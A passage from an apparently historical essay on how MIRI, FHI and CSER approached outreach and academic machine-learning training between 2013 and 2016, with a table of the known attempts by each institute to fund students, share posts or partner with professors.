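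Steinhardt had made a milder form of this criticism directly to Muehlhauser in January 2014. According to notes of their conversation (MIRI 2014), he thought differences in culture and communication were perhaps a bigger obstacle than the number of unfamiliar steps in MIRI's arguments. Steinhardt would have begun with the harm that badly engineered systems can do and pointed out that people increasingly relied on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser replied that he had once drafted a piece along those lines, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but that some people were not excited about that framing.

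MIRI had already decided to leave most public outreach to others. In its 2014 plan, it noted that FHI, CSER and the Future of Life Institute had succeeded partly because of their university affiliations and impressive advisory boards. By 2016, according to MIRI's Rob Bensinger, it was spending about six hours on research for every hour on outreach, and using more of its outreach time to talk to AI research groups.

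MIRI's manner cannot have been the only cause of the scepticism, because FHI faced it too. Sandberg recalls that many of FHI's topics once drew "sneers of derision", even though the institute was part of Oxford. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with describing the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was paying attention to it. MIRI may have put off some researchers it had helped make aware of the problem.

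One FHI researcher first donated to MIRI in 2016, after changing his mind about how urgently it needed to win over academics. Two or three years earlier, he had thought that AI safety should engage far more with mainstream AI research and grow into an academic field, that MIRI's work was badly suited to this, and that its abstract problems could wait. By 2016 other people were building the field quickly, so he thought MIRI could more usefully concentrate on what it did differently, though he still considered academic engagement important. At least one person at FHI had therefore seen the need for an academic field before others were quickly building one.

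### What the institutes could have tried

Between 2013 and 2016, each institute had three plausible ways to help train an ML researcher without becoming a university department. It could pay for a student in a computing or engineering department, share a post with such a department, or partner with a sympathetic professor. The table lists the known attempts and the nearest equivalents.

| | MIRI | FHI | CSER |
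|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a student | No known attempt | None known before the scholarships of 2018 | No known attempt |
| A joint post | No known attempt | Senior posts outside philosophy "nearly impossible"; no particular ML post known | No known attempt |
| A partnership with a university or professor | Talks with UC Berkeley in 2014, outcome unclear | Work with Michael Osborne on jobs and automation, but no known joint student | Helped to set up the Leverhulme centre, with Zoubin Ghahramani as deputy director and a branch under Russell |

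MIRI's talks with Berkeley were the most direct attempt. In June 2014 it was talking to the university's development staff, who normally deal with donations, about several possible collaborations meant to make it easier for researchers to work closely with MIRI "from within a leading academic institution". Those researchers might have included doctoral students, though MIRI did not mention them. The overview of the year in MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) lists two new research fellows, the MIRIx programme, visiting researchers and 14 technical papers and reports, but no agreement with a university.

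A joint post was the hardest option because it needed two employers to agree. Sandberg's remark about senior appointments suggests that FHI at least looked into them, but he does not say when or in which subjects.

Paying for a student was much easier. Funding one student for a year at the cost of Levine and Dragan's project would have taken roughly 7% of the $1,237,557 that MIRI raised in 2014. But a professor would have controlled the student's work, which made this option unattractive to MIRI because it put its own recruitment first.

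FHI had less money to spare. Supporting one British student for three years would have used more than half of the reserves and general funds it had in April 2014. It was so short of money that year that MIRI referred some potential donors to it. The 2015 grants made a studentship easier to afford, if the donors allowed the money to be spent on one.
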